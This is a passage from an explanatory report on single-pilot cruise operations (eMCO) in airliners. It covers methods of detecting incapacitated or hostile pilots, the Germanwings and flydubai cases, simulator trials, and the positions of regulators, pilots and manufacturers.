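The seizure was the first symptom of a neurological condition that no routine medical examination would have found. A study cited in the report estimates that a group of 10,000 airline pilots would together have about one seizure in flight every four years. The commission recommended that EASA tell airlines about the incident so that they could reassess the risks of leaving one pilot alone.

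### Ways of detecting incapacitation

Incapacitation can be total or partial, and obvious or subtle. A pilot who collapses is easy to notice from the next seat, but one who is confused may go on talking and pressing buttons. In a 1971 experiment described by Rutten and colleagues, a pilot's simulated subtle incapacitation went undetected for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, with an average of a minute and a half. Crews are taught to suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages. If the pilot is alone in the cockpit, equipment or the cabin crew would have to detect it.

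Equipment can detect whether a pilot is using the controls. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor registers switch actions on the autopilot panel, the displays, the navigation computer and the radio, and shows the message "PILOT RESPONSE" if none occurs for a set time. A trial of a similar Airbus device on 28 flights found that pilot inputs alone were not enough to judge impairment from fatigue. Activity does not prove that a pilot is well, either. The Lufthansa first officer's movements during the seizure also changed the weather radar's mode and switched on the Morse signal of a navigation beacon, and a monitor that counted any switch movement would have recorded these as pilot activity.

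Trains instead use a switch that the driver must operate regularly, or a warning sounds and the brakes come on. Rutten and colleagues think a similar device could work in eMCO with less frequent checks. But drivers can come to operate the switch without paying attention, and repeated use can injure muscles and joints. An incapacitated driver may also keep a foot pedal pressed, as happened before the Waterfall rail accident in Australia in 2003. An aircraft also can't stop when its pilot fails to respond, as a train can.

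Eye tracking can detect closed eyelids or a fixed stare without requiring the pilot to do anything. Sunglasses, drooping eyelids and changes in light can spoil the measurement, and a fixed camera cannot see the eyes when the pilot turns away. A missing heartbeat is a clear sign of incapacitation, but a loose heart sensor can produce the same reading. Making these systems less sensitive avoids many false alarms but delays the warning by minutes. European privacy law may also forbid the continuous collection of pilots' medical data, and pilots may refuse it.

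Cabin crew visits avoid most of these problems, because a person can recognise pale skin or confused speech. But if someone checks every 20 minutes, a sudden incapacitation will go unnoticed for ten minutes on average, about as long as the Lufthansa first officer was alone. More frequent visits would take crew away from the passengers and open the secure door more often. Crew could keep the door shut by calling over the interphone, but a call tests only whether the pilot can speak.

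No single method detects every kind of incapacitation, so Rutten and colleagues recommend a combination, which would have to detect severe fatigue as well as illness. When they asked pilots what kinds of incapacitation or impairment they had seen, 39 per cent of the usable answers mentioned fatigue and 28 per cent gastroenteritis. A detector would therefore probably find more sleeping pilots than unconscious ones, and a loud alarm may be enough to wake a sleeping pilot.

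The frequency of incapacitation is uncertain. An American study of airline pilots in the 1990s found 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. The pilots in the survey reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague once per 10,000 hours on average, more than 200 times the rate in the American study. A few extreme answers and a loose understanding of "incapacitation" probably inflated the survey figure, while official records miss unreported events.

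### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose incapacitation occurs once per million flight hours. This is about the highest estimate that Rutten and colleagues give for sudden and complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 64. Suppose also that a detector notices 95 per cent of cases and gives one false alarm per thousand hours. Both of these figures are invented. In a million hours it would produce:

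real alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, so a system that took over the aircraft at every alarm would almost always take it from a healthy pilot.

A follow-up check improves the odds. The system asks the pilot to press a button, and alert pilots do so 99.9 per cent of the time, while incapacitated pilots never do. Of the 1,000 false alarms, one goes unanswered, along with the 0.95 real ones:

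share of unanswered alarms that are real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) = 49 per cent

A second check should use a different channel, such as a call from the cabin crew. If it reaches nine in ten of the alert pilots who did not answer the first, the share of unanswered alarms that are real rises to 90 per cent.

The result depends on how common incapacitation is. For pilots aged 25 to 34, the highest estimate is about one case in 17 million hours. At that rate, only about 5 per cent of alarms that went unanswered after the first check would be real, which is still above the 2 per cent at which calling the absent pilot was worthwhile in the earlier example.

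It also depends on the doubtful assumption that incapacitated pilots never respond. The Lufthansa first officer was still visibly unwell when he opened the door, so he might have been able to press a button. If half of the incapacitated pilots pressed it, the share of unanswered alarms that are real would fall to 32 per cent, and the system would wrongly clear the pilots who responded. A question that requires thought, such as the name of the next point on the route, would detect more incapacitated pilots. But busy, healthy pilots would also fail it more often, so it is better used only when other signs of trouble persist.

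In these figures, missed cases are a smaller problem than false alarms. The detector misses one incapacitation in 20 million hours. Rutten and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as major, which allows one such failure in 100,000 hours. That classification makes sense only if the aircraft can keep flying safely by itself. If the incapacitated pilot also disconnected the autopilot, a missed case could be catastrophic, and one in 20 million hours would be 50 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

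### What each stage may authorise

The stronger the evidence, the more the system may do. The following stages are a proposal based on the invented figures.

| Stage | Chance that the pilot is incapacitated | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 0.1 per cent | Ask the remaining pilot to respond |
| No answer to the first check | 49 per cent | Call the absent pilot and the cabin crew; re-engage the autopilot if it has disconnected |
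| No answer through a second channel | 90 per cent | Tell controllers that no pilot is responding; prepare a diversion |
| Absent pilot cannot be reached either | Higher, but depends on why nobody answers | Choose an airport, and land if the aircraft can |

A clear answer from either pilot should stop the sequence and return any task the system has taken. The autopilot step guards against the accident that the Lufthansa flight narrowly avoided. It is also a mild override, because it affects only a pilot who has failed to respond.

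On the Lufthansa flight, the rudder warning could have started the first check at 10:32:19. If the remaining pilot had 30 seconds to respond, the system would have called the captain at 10:32:49. If the captain took as long to return as in the earlier lavatory case, he would have reached the cockpit at about 10:34, more than five minutes before he first tried the door. He would also have known from the call that his colleague was not responding, so he could have used the emergency code at once instead of spending nearly two and a half minutes on other attempts to get in.

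During eMCO, the absent pilot might still be affected by sleep inertia when they return. Rutten and colleagues advise the returning pilot to check first that the aircraft is in a safe state, then make sure the incapacitated pilot cannot obstruct the controls, with help from the cabin crew if necessary. They warn that cabin crew who do not realise the returning pilot has just woken up may be unsure who is in charge. The crews should agree before the flight on who would be in charge.

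The medical rules would need revision too. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization recommends a risk method that assumes a second pilot in the cockpit reduces the risk from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. In Europe, pilots aged 60 to 64 may fly commercially only in a crew of at least two, and some younger pilots have the same restriction on their medical certificates. Rutten and colleagues treat an eMCO segment as single-pilot flying, which would exclude all of these pilots.

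### A pilot who can answer the checks

A hostile pilot is awake, knows the procedures and can press the button. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit during cruise. The first officer set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet and kept the captain locked out. The aircraft descended from 38,000 feet for about ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The BEA's final report concluded that the first officer had acted deliberately.

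The Germanwings co-pilot did not answer the controllers or the people at the door, so from outside the cockpit he could have been unconscious. EASA lists this crash with three other events in which one pilot was alone: the Lufthansa incident, a 2012 Transavia flight whose first officer had fallen asleep, and the 2013 crash of a LAM Mozambique Airlines aircraft, which investigators attributed to the captain's inputs. A pilot may be silent because of illness, sleep or intent. On the Germanwings flight, the commands to the autopilot, which flew the descent exactly as instructed, distinguished intent from the other two.

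The flydubai flight of 30 September 2026 differs because both pilots were in the cockpit. According to Gulf News' *flydubai incident* (2026), prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates accuse the first officer of attacking the captain with an emergency axe on the way from Dubai to Tel Aviv. They allege he planned to crash the Boeing 737 into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. A pilot travelling on board to work the return flight noticed the cockpit door repeatedly opening and closing and used the access code to get in. He, a cabin crew member and several passengers rescued the captain and restrained the first officer. The return flight's captain and co-pilot then regained control and landed in Saudi Arabia.

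Some details remain unsettled. UA.News' *UAE President awards flydubai crew Order of Zayed II*, citing The National, reports that the aircraft lost 17,000 feet in less than a minute and that the captain said he opened the door himself. The Straits Times' *First flydubai flight since attack lands in Israel* reports a similar drop of about 5,000 metres. These press accounts do not establish how much of the descent the first officer commanded and how much resulted from the struggle.

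The later findings come from prosecutors, and the allegations remain untested. Another Gulf News article reports that the suspect allegedly confessed with his lawyer present and claimed he acted alone. India opened an investigation because the captain is Indian, and on 20 November it was still waiting for documents from the Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *India sends mutual legal assistance request to UAE* (2026).

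Screening can stop some dangerous pilots before they reach a cockpit. Arab News' *Flydubai resumes flights to Israel halted after September pilot crash attempt* (2026) reports that Israel has since tightened its vetting of foreign airline crews. But prosecutors said that none of flydubai's recruitment checks had revealed the first officer's alleged beliefs or intentions, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai investigation* (2026). Rutten and colleagues write that medical examinations also miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems because pilots fear losing their licences. Most pilots with such problems are no danger to anyone, and treating them all as suspects would give them another reason to hide an illness.

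### A second person in the cockpit

EASA has changed its advice twice. Three days after the Germanwings crash, it recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. Some airlines refused, arguing that the practice created more security risk than it removed. In July 2016, EASA told airlines to assess the risk and decide for themselves. Lufthansa later dropped its two-person rule because it judged that the rule did not make flying safer. In May 2026, EASA reinstated the original recommendation as its preferred approach, citing the Lufthansa incident among others.

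The new bulletin describes the second person's job in more detail. That person operates the door, keeps distractions away from the pilot and raises the alarm if something goes wrong, but may not sit in a pilot's seat unless qualified. A cabin crew member in this role should have adequate experience, and the airline should leave its senior cabin crew in the cabin to manage any emergency there. The advice does not cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew or cockpits without a spare seat. An airline may also do without the second person if it can show its regulator an equivalent level of safety.

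EASA says that experience in countries where the practice is compulsory, including the United States, China and Japan, shows no new risk that outweighs the risk of a pilot being locked out. These events are so rare that a few years without an accident cannot prove this. Still, the practice has a clear benefit when a pilot falls ill. The Spanish commission argues that a second person on the Lufthansa flight could have recognised the seizure, alerted the crew and opened the door.

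The benefit is smaller against a hostile pilot. A cabin crew member could let the captain back in, and having a witness might deter an attack. But the crew member could be overpowered, or might not understand that a target altitude of 100 feet is wrong. According to prosecutors, the flydubai captain was attacked by a colleague who had full access to the cockpit and its axe, so having two people in the cockpit does not guarantee safety. The practice also brings in an extra person, who could be hostile too, and means the door is opened more often.

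These drawbacks seem acceptable during a lavatory visit in return for having someone who can open the door. In eMCO, a cabin crew member would have to sit in the cockpit for up to two and a half hours and still could not fly the aircraft. An airline that had to provide this might do better to carry a third pilot.

### Automatic protection against a dive

Software could prevent a pilot from flying an aircraft into the ground by comparing the commanded path with the terrain ahead. In the Germanwings crash, the target altitude of 100 feet over the Alps would have failed this check immediately. A limit on the rate of descent would be less effective. It would prevent a plunge of 17,000 feet in a minute, but not the Germanwings descent, which averaged a little over 3,000 feet a minute, an ordinary rate for an airliner.

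The system could ask the pilot to confirm the altitude, call the absent pilot and alert controllers. These steps would take little effort and would catch typing errors. They would not stop a determined pilot, but the captain of the Germanwings flight would have learned of the descent soon after it began.

The system would also have to reject the pilot's confirmation to stop the descent. That conflicts with the lesson of MCAS, that pilots must be able to overrule automation acting on false data. The system would also need an exception for landing, including emergency landings at unplanned airports. If the minimum altitude did not apply near runways, the system would protect airports less well than mountainsides, and the alleged target of the flydubai attack was an airport terminal.

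### Locking out a pilot

The strongest protection is for the system to stop accepting the pilot's commands altogether, but whether this saves lives depends on how often it locks out a pilot who is neither incapacitated nor hostile.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lone pilot tries to crash an airliner once in every 100 million hours, and that a lockout would stop nine in ten attempts. The lockout would then prevent 0.9 crashes per 100 million hours. Suppose it also wrongly locks out a healthy, well-meaning pilot once every million hours, or 100 times in the same period. If more than 0.9 per cent of those wrongful lockouts ended in a crash, the system would cause more crashes than it prevented.

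Most wrongful lockouts in a quiet cruise would be harmless, because the autopilot would keep flying the aircraft. But they would be most likely in emergencies, when human judgement is most valuable and an innocent pilot has good reason to do something alarming. A pilot gliding with both engines stopped, or descending fast towards the nearest runway with a fire on board, may look very much like one who intends to crash.

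The system would also have to identify which pilot to lock out. If two pilots are fighting over the controls, software cannot distinguish the attacker from the defender by the forces on the control columns. If the absent pilot could request a lockout from the cabin, a hostile captain could leave the cockpit and have an innocent first officer locked out.

An operator on the ground could weigh evidence that the onboard system lacks. During a descent like the Germanwings flight's, controllers could report that they had not cleared it, and the captain could say over a cabin telephone that the cockpit door was locked. Ten minutes might be long enough for the operator to combine these reports and act. The flydubai plunge, if it took less than a minute, would have been over before an operator understood it.

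The earlier objection about hackers applies here too. Under the illustrative figures, one crash per 100 million hours caused by an attack on the data link would cancel the whole benefit. Requiring two people in separate places to approve a lockout would make intrusion harder but use up some of the ten minutes.

Until someone can show that wrongful lockouts and intrusions would be rare enough, a system should override only a pilot who has stopped responding, and should return control as soon as that pilot answers clearly. A hostile pilot can therefore keep control by answering. A second person who can open the door and an early alert to the absent pilot offer less protection against a hostile pilot than a lockout does, but they do not take control away from an innocent pilot when they go wrong.

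## Whether a system can make up for the absent pilot

Few flights have a hostile or unconscious pilot. On an ordinary flight, the second pilot mainly shares the work and catches mistakes, so a system that made up for an absent pilot would have to do both. Two simulator studies, one in a modern Airbus and the other in an older Boeing, examined how well crews manage when one pilot is away.

### The A350 trials

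*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on nine two-man crews who flew an Airbus A350-900 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Most of the pilots worked for western European airlines, and the researchers excluded anyone who flew for a manufacturer. The captain in command always rested while the other pilot flew, so no commander had to make a decision alone.

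The captain waited in a briefing room or coffee bar rather than sleeping, and a researcher brought him back two or three minutes after his colleague called. To simulate sleep inertia, he was supposed to take no part in the work until 15 minutes after the call.

Each crew flew two scenarios. On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger as the aircraft passed Portugal. The passenger was unconscious ten minutes later and stable ten minutes after that. After another five minutes, a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon, the most obvious diversion airport. On a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated over the north-east Atlantic. A second system began losing fluid as the captain sat down, which left the aircraft dependent on its electrical backup.

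After each flight, the pilots rated their workload from 0 to 10 on six scales, including mental demand. They also answered ten questions about how well they had understood the situation, which the researchers combined into a score:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

A higher score is better, and the maximum is 70. The table gives typical ratings, mostly medians.

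| Scenario and phase | Mental demand on the pilot flying | Awareness of the pilot flying | Awareness of the captain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, before the captain resumed duty | 3.0 | 39.0 | 49.6 |
| Medical, afterwards | 4.0 | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| Hydraulic, before the captain resumed duty | 7.9 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Hydraulic, afterwards | 6.8 | 37.4 | 38.6 |

The hydraulic failures were much harder work than the medical emergency, but the pilots' ratings varied widely. For the time they spent alone or waiting for the captain to recover, two of the nine pilots rated the mental demand at 10 and two rated it at zero.

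The awareness scores are more surprising, because the captains rated their own awareness higher than the pilots who had been in the cockpit throughout rated theirs. Rutten and colleagues infer from this that the captains caught up quickly, and most captains said the aircraft's status pages had made this easy. But people cannot easily account for what they have missed when they rate their own awareness. In one medical run, the returned captain at first chose Lisbon because he had overlooked an official notice about the airport.

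### What an early call changed

Four pilots called the captain after the first or second message about the sick passenger, while the other five waited until the doctor asked for a landing. In the project's final report, Rutten and colleagues write that pilots who expected the problem to grow and ended the rest period early had a lower workload. The individual ratings, averaged below, support this only weakly.

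| Average mental demand on the pilot flying | Called early (4 pilots) | Called late (5 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the captain resumed duty | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Afterwards | 5.9 | 2.6 |

The two groups are equal in the first row because one early caller gave a rating of 8.5. His crew had chosen a nearby airport, which left little time to prepare. His captain was back in the seat but still waiting out the recovery period when the emergency call came. The early callers' median rating for this phase was better, at 2.5 against 4.2.

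Three of the four pilots who called early had their captain back on duty before the emergency, which helps explain their higher ratings in the second row. Calling early therefore seems to have affected who was available for the hardest part of the flight more than it reduced the total work. That is still a good reason to call early, but the comparison is weak evidence for a rule because the pilots chose when to call, and those who felt the most strain may have called first.

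Several late callers said their priority was to reach the destination rather than abandon a flight at the first sign of illness. The participants thought that more experienced pilots would wait longer, but the two groups' experience overlapped considerably. The early callers had 3,200 to 11,000 flight hours, and the late callers had 6,000 to 15,000.

### Mistakes and corrections

One late caller, who had 12,000 flight hours, chose Lisbon while alone because he had overlooked that the airport was closed. After returning, his captain also asked for radar guidance to Lisbon. In the briefing that followed, the pilot flying explained what had happened and realised his mistake. The crew then changed to Faro, a few minutes farther away.

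The captain helped by leading the discussion, but did not spot the closure himself. Software could easily have caught this error by comparing the chosen airport with a list of closed ones. But a conversation can also expose mistakes that nobody has programmed software to check for, so a system that caught the Lisbon error would demonstrate only part of what a replacement for the captain must do.

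In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the captain resumed duty. The crew later changed the airport in four of those eight runs. Not all of the changes were clear improvements. One was from Lisbon to Faro and another from Prestwick to Shannon. The other two took the aircraft to London, about an hour farther than the nearer airports, with both hydraulic systems failed.

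Crews chose London because they had calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, the backward push from the engines that helps an aircraft stop. The failures had not affected reverse thrust, but without it the required runway length exceeded 3,400 metres, which ruled out every nearby airport. Rutten and colleagues write that three crews made this calculation and flew to London, although their table of outcomes lists London for only two. They could not establish whether the pilots had left out reverse thrust deliberately, and they leave open whether the longer runway was worth another hour in a damaged aircraft. If the omission was a mistake, having two pilots on duty did not prevent it.

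In one run, a pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. A second alarm from the aircraft's own alerting system alerted him without a colleague's help, and he re-engaged the autopilot at once.

The researchers present their findings as qualitative, and the trials cannot support much stronger claims. No crew flew either scenario with both pilots on duty throughout, so it is unclear which mistakes the captain's absence caused. Five of the nine captains in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one broke the recovery rule, some by calculating landing performance for their colleague. The ratings for the first phase therefore probably understate how hard it is to work alone. The runs also ended once the crew had chosen an airport, before landing.

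Eighteen runs are far too few to detect rare dangers. If lone pilots made a fatal mistake in 15 per cent of such emergencies, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 18 independent runs. The results also don't transfer easily to other aircraft. Several pilots said the A350's automation had made the hydraulic failures manageable, and that they would have been harder to handle in an A320 or A330.

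### NASA's comparison in an older cockpit

NASA and the FAA had already compared flying with one pilot to flying with two, which the Munich trials did not do. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes the results, which NASA researchers published in September 2017. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator between Denver and Albuquerque. The simulator's cockpit had the standard equipment of the time and no new technology for a lone pilot.

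The pilots flew in three arrangements: two on duty, one on duty while the other rested, and one alone. The resting pilot wore a device that shut out the sights and sounds of the flight until his colleague called him back. The researchers introduced six kinds of failure, including unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a hydraulic leak, the loss of two generators and a rudder trim that moved without a command. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues analyse another, a drive shaft failure.

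During failures, pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than those in either of the other arrangements. They dropped tasks and left out steps, though every crew landed safely. Two pilots on duty followed checklists more accurately and kept the aircraft closer to its intended path. In normal flight, workload ratings were almost the same for one pilot and two, although a questionnaire after the flights showed a significant difference.

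After each flight, the pilots judged how safe the arrangement had been.

| Flight conditions | Two on duty | One resting | One alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Acceptable, or nearly so | Acceptable, or nearly so | Unacceptable |
| With a failure | Safety reduced but preserved, close to unacceptable for some failures | Generally unacceptable | Unacceptable, apart from a few ratings |

The middle column matters most for eMCO. The pilots accepted the arrangement in quiet conditions but generally not during failures, even though the resting pilot was close at hand and had not been asleep for two hours. One said he would not object if the crew could recall the absent pilot within 90 seconds. In the invented rest-area case, the pilot needed more than 25 minutes to return.

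Werfelman also relays examples of what the second pilot contributed. Holding the aircraft against the faulty rudder trim took considerable strength, and two pilots could share the effort. Some crews knew that Grand Junction, Colorado, was a suitable but little-used airport, or that losing generators would affect cabin pressure, an effect the checklist did not mention. Others used uneven engine thrust to help balance the fuel. A well-designed system could store both facts and apply steady force to the controls. An improvised technique would be harder to program, because the designers would have to anticipate the need for it.

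The comparison is good evidence that a second pilot helps in an older cockpit, but only weak evidence about a newer one. NASA's researchers thought that more of the existing automation, which they called "strong, silent and yet brittle", would not be enough. They wanted systems that could take on a delegated goal, adapt to the pilot and keep the pilot informed. They also considered it essential to be able to detect an incapacitated pilot reliably before reducing the crew.

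### What EASA's conclusion means

EASA wanted its research project to establish whether eMCO could be as safe as today's two-pilot flights. In the final report of June 2025, Rutten and colleagues conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main concerns are the detection of incapacitation, cross-checking and sleep inertia. The report does not necessarily express EASA's opinion, but EASA has reached much the same conclusion about present cockpits.

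This conclusion leaves open whether eMCO is less safe than two-pilot flying, equally safe or safer. The project did not show that eMCO is unsafe, and could not have done so with nine crews in one simulator experiment and five in the other.

Besides the lack of data, the conclusion rests on specific protections that a second pilot provides and for which the researchers found no adequate replacement. For example, they consider the available equipment slower and less accurate than a colleague at detecting incapacitation. They also write that software could check some predictable tasks, but that present technology cannot check every decision.

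The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of several systems that might close these gaps. For instance, they said that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but not how the equipment would work or what it could detect. The researchers therefore could not assess the complete aircraft the manufacturers had in mind. A better system may exist, but a regulator cannot approve a flight because of equipment it has not examined.

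The standard is also ambiguous. By definition, eMCO must provide an equivalent *overall* level of safety, so a loss in one area could be offset by a gain in another. For many individual events, however, the researchers apply a stricter test and ask what would make that event as safe as it is with two pilots.

Suppose, with invented figures, that flying with one pilot in cruise adds three accidents per billion flight hours, while better rest prevents four during landing. eMCO would be safer overall, even though it failed the test for events in cruise. If better rest prevented only one, eMCO would be less safe. Nobody knows the real figures, so checking each event separately is a sensible precaution. But failing one check does not prove that eMCO is more dangerous overall.

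### The pilots' case

The pilots' associations argue that no system can replace cross-checking and the redundancy of a second person who can take over everything. Their best argument is that a second pilot is not limited to planned checks. A colleague can notice an odd tone of voice, question a hasty decision or remember an airport that is missing from the list. ALPA, the US Air Line Pilots Association, also cites a warning that incapacitation could be catastrophic in single-pilot operations, where no other pilot can be called back to the controls.

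Almost all the participants in the Munich trials shared the concern about cross-checking. They described a pilot who hears a controller's instruction, reads it back correctly and then sets the wrong heading. Software could compare the setting with an instruction sent as text, but over voice radio it would first have to interpret the controller's speech, as the experimental Boeing taxi system already does on the ground. Software could therefore probably close this gap, but closing individual gaps would not prove that no others remained.

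The manufacturers can fairly reply that second pilots miss things too. The Lisbon captain did not notice the closure, and any crew that left out reverse thrust by mistake did so with two pilots available. The fair comparison for a new system is a real second pilot, who is sometimes tired, distracted or too junior to object.

ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) adds that pilots learn better when they fly in a two-pilot crew. A first officer who spent several hours of each flight alone would see less of how an experienced captain works. This could affect safety years later, and a simulator study of a single flight would not detect it.

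ALPA also cites polls, including one of its own, in which the public disapproved of flying with fewer pilots. The polls may matter to airlines that need to sell tickets, but they are not evidence of danger. The union's members would lose jobs if airlines needed fewer pilots, and manufacturers want to sell new aircraft, so there is reason to check both groups' claims carefully.

### The manufacturers' case

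Rutten and colleagues report that manufacturers consider cockpits already automated enough for one pilot to fly long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps, and say new equipment, procedures and training would supply what is missing. In *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, Johnson writes that NASA began studying single-pilot airliners in 2012 because advances in automation might make them possible, though he expected significant challenges.

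The strongest argument for eMCO is that it could reduce fatigue. Two pilots who stay in their seats through the night may both be tired at the landing, one of the most dangerous parts of the flight. eMCO would give them longer planned sleep than a 45-minute controlled rest. The pilots in NASA's experiment were not entirely negative about the arrangement, and thought it could help against fatigue.

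However, Rutten and colleagues could not determine whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested. Pilots may not sleep during a rest period, and the captains in the A320 experiment became very tired while flying alone. Any benefit also depends on how airlines use eMCO. Crews might arrive fresher if airlines kept today's duty hours, but some or all of that gain could disappear if airlines used eMCO to lengthen flights or carry fewer pilots.

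The researchers assumed that duty limits would stay the same, so they expected no economic benefit, only the expense of new equipment, procedures and training. In the same report, they describe fewer pilots on long-haul flights as an aim of the concept. The commercial case for eMCO therefore seems to depend on changing the limits, which would also weaken the argument from fatigue.

Supporters of automation can also point to human error. Kramer and colleagues note that the flight crew is listed in accident statistics as a causal factor in more than 60 per cent of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. But nobody systematically counts the accidents that crews prevent. As a hypothetical example, if crews contributed to six accidents a year and prevented 100, removing pilots would avoid the six but allow the 100, unless machines could prevent them. The 60 per cent figure is also not enough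 to decide how many pilots to have, because it does not measure how often a second pilot corrected the first.

### EASA's case for new technology first

EASA says cockpit technology must improve before the agency considers leaving one pilot alone. This order would let airlines try a new system while both pilots are still at the controls. Software could check the crew's choices in the background, and researchers could count how many real mistakes it caught, how many it missed and how often it objected to a correct decision. If the software proved useful, it would make today's flights safer even if eMCO were never introduced.

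Manufacturers could rightly object that a system that works well with two pilots may not work well with one, since two people can share the job of supervising it. Trials with a lone pilot would still be necessary, at first in simulators. One participant in Munich suggested that airlines could later introduce eMCO only in a limited area, such as the North Atlantic tracks, where controllers can send text messages and all the traffic is professional. This would reduce some risks, but a lone pilot over an ocean may be hours from an airport.

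### Facts and the burden of proof

Some of these disagreements are about facts that experiments could establish. Others are about how much evidence is enough and who should have to provide it.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does software catch as many mistakes as a second pilot? | Factual | Trials in which researchers plant mistakes |
| Are crews less tired at landing after eMCO? | Factual | Sleep and performance measurements on complete flights |
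| Can equipment detect incapacitation as quickly as a colleague? | Factual | Tests with simulated illness and many healthy pilots |
| May better rest compensate for weaker cross-checking? | Partly factual, partly about the standard | Accident estimates and a decision on whether to allow the exchange |
| Should eMCO wait until somebody proves it safe? | Burden of proof | A decision by regulators |

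Answering the first question would require a larger experiment than the one in Munich, expensive but feasible. Suppose two pilots catch 90 per cent of planted mistakes, while a lone pilot with software catches 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 200 planted mistakes in each group. With ten mistakes per crew, that means at least 20 crews in each group, and probably more, because a crew's chances of catching each mistake are not independent.

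Proving directly from accident rates that eMCO is safe is not feasible. To be 95 per cent confident that eMCO segments had fewer than one fatal accident in 10 million hours, regulators would need about 30 million hours without a fatal accident. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 2,000 hours a year with one pilot at the controls, would take 150 years to fly that many. Requiring such proof in advance would in effect ban eMCO permanently, but allowing eMCO until accident statistics proved it dangerous would leave passengers bearing the risk while the evidence accumulated.

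A workable standard lies between these positions. Manufacturers propose the change and control the designs, so it is reasonable to ask them to supply the evidence. Regulators should say beforehand which tests would be sufficient, so that passing them does not lead to demands for more. Pilots' associations could help choose the planted mistakes, since they know which ones a second pilot catches in practice.

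Outside scrutiny would help too. Ferraiuolo (2025) records in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the project consulted manufacturers, airlines, regulators and pilots' associations, but decided not to involve the wider research community. The final event was planned as a public one for at least 50 outside participants, but became a restricted meeting of 28 people. Outsiders can examine the results in the public technical reports, but they had less chance to influence the experiments.

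### The state of the rules

The 2025 findings are meant to inform EASA's work on eMCO rules, numbered RMT.0739. Rutten and colleagues call for solutions to the problems they found but give no date by which airlines could begin eMCO. The missing criteria for ending a rest early would also have to be settled. Until the rules change, European airlines must follow the present requirements for two-pilot crews.

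A European decision would not change American law. ALPA points out that US rules require at least two pilots in the cockpit of large passenger and cargo aircraft, and extra crew members on long-haul flights.

In September 2026, the FAA moved in the opposite direction for some smaller jets, withdrawing exemptions that had allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citations. The FAA's accident comparison covered two groups of aircraft that were both flown by a single pilot, so it can't show whether two pilots are safer than one. A difference between the groups could reflect the aircraft, the pilots' training or the kinds of flights they made. To estimate what a second pilot adds, the FAA would have had to compare similar Citations flown by one pilot and by two. Even that comparison would reveal little about eMCO, in which a second pilot is on board but may be asleep.
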